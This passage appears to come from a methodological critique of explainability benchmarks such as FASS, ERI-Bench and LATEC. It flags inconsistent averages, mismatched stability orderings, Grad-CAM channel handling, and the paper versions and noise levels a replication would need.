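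Their retention rates are also inconsistent. The average over the five kinds of change is 13.5%, but the average over the three datasets is 34.6%. These should be equal, because both are averages over the same combinations of dataset, network and change.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also write that stability is highest on ImageNet, then CIFAR-10, then COCO, for every explainer, but in their results this order holds only for Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME score higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, by 0.083, 0.065 and 0.036 respectively.

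The top-100 overlap may treat explainers differently too. FASS compares attributions with three colour channels, but Grad-CAM produces a single map, and the main text doesn't explain how that map is converted. If the code copies it into each channel, the 100 highest values cover only about 33 pixels, whereas for Integrated Gradients they could cover up to 100.

### Versions, replications and standards

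The ERI-Bench table and formulas come from the paper's first version, which Sengupta and colleagues submitted on 4 February 2026. A revision could correct the labels without changing the experiments, so a citation of an ERI score should name the version and the formula.

An exact replication would need σ, but a partial one could be done without it. A team with the trained models could search for the noise level at which Integrated Gradients reaches the published 0.9968 on brain recordings. It could then test SHAP, DeepLIFT and permutation importance at that level and compare the results with the published entries. If these also matched, the noise entries would be reproducible. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the distance and the number of integration steps are also uncertain.

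Readers can also check one benchmark's broad conclusions against another's. The main finding of FASS is that Grad-CAM is more stable than Integrated Gradients. In LATEC's image results, Grad-CAM ranks higher on four of the six robustness metrics. This gives the finding some independent support, but it depends on how the tester measures stability.

An official standard could prescribe the noise level, the distance and the rule for changed predictions, but Dembinsky and colleagues found in their 2026 review that the field still lacked standardised protocols.
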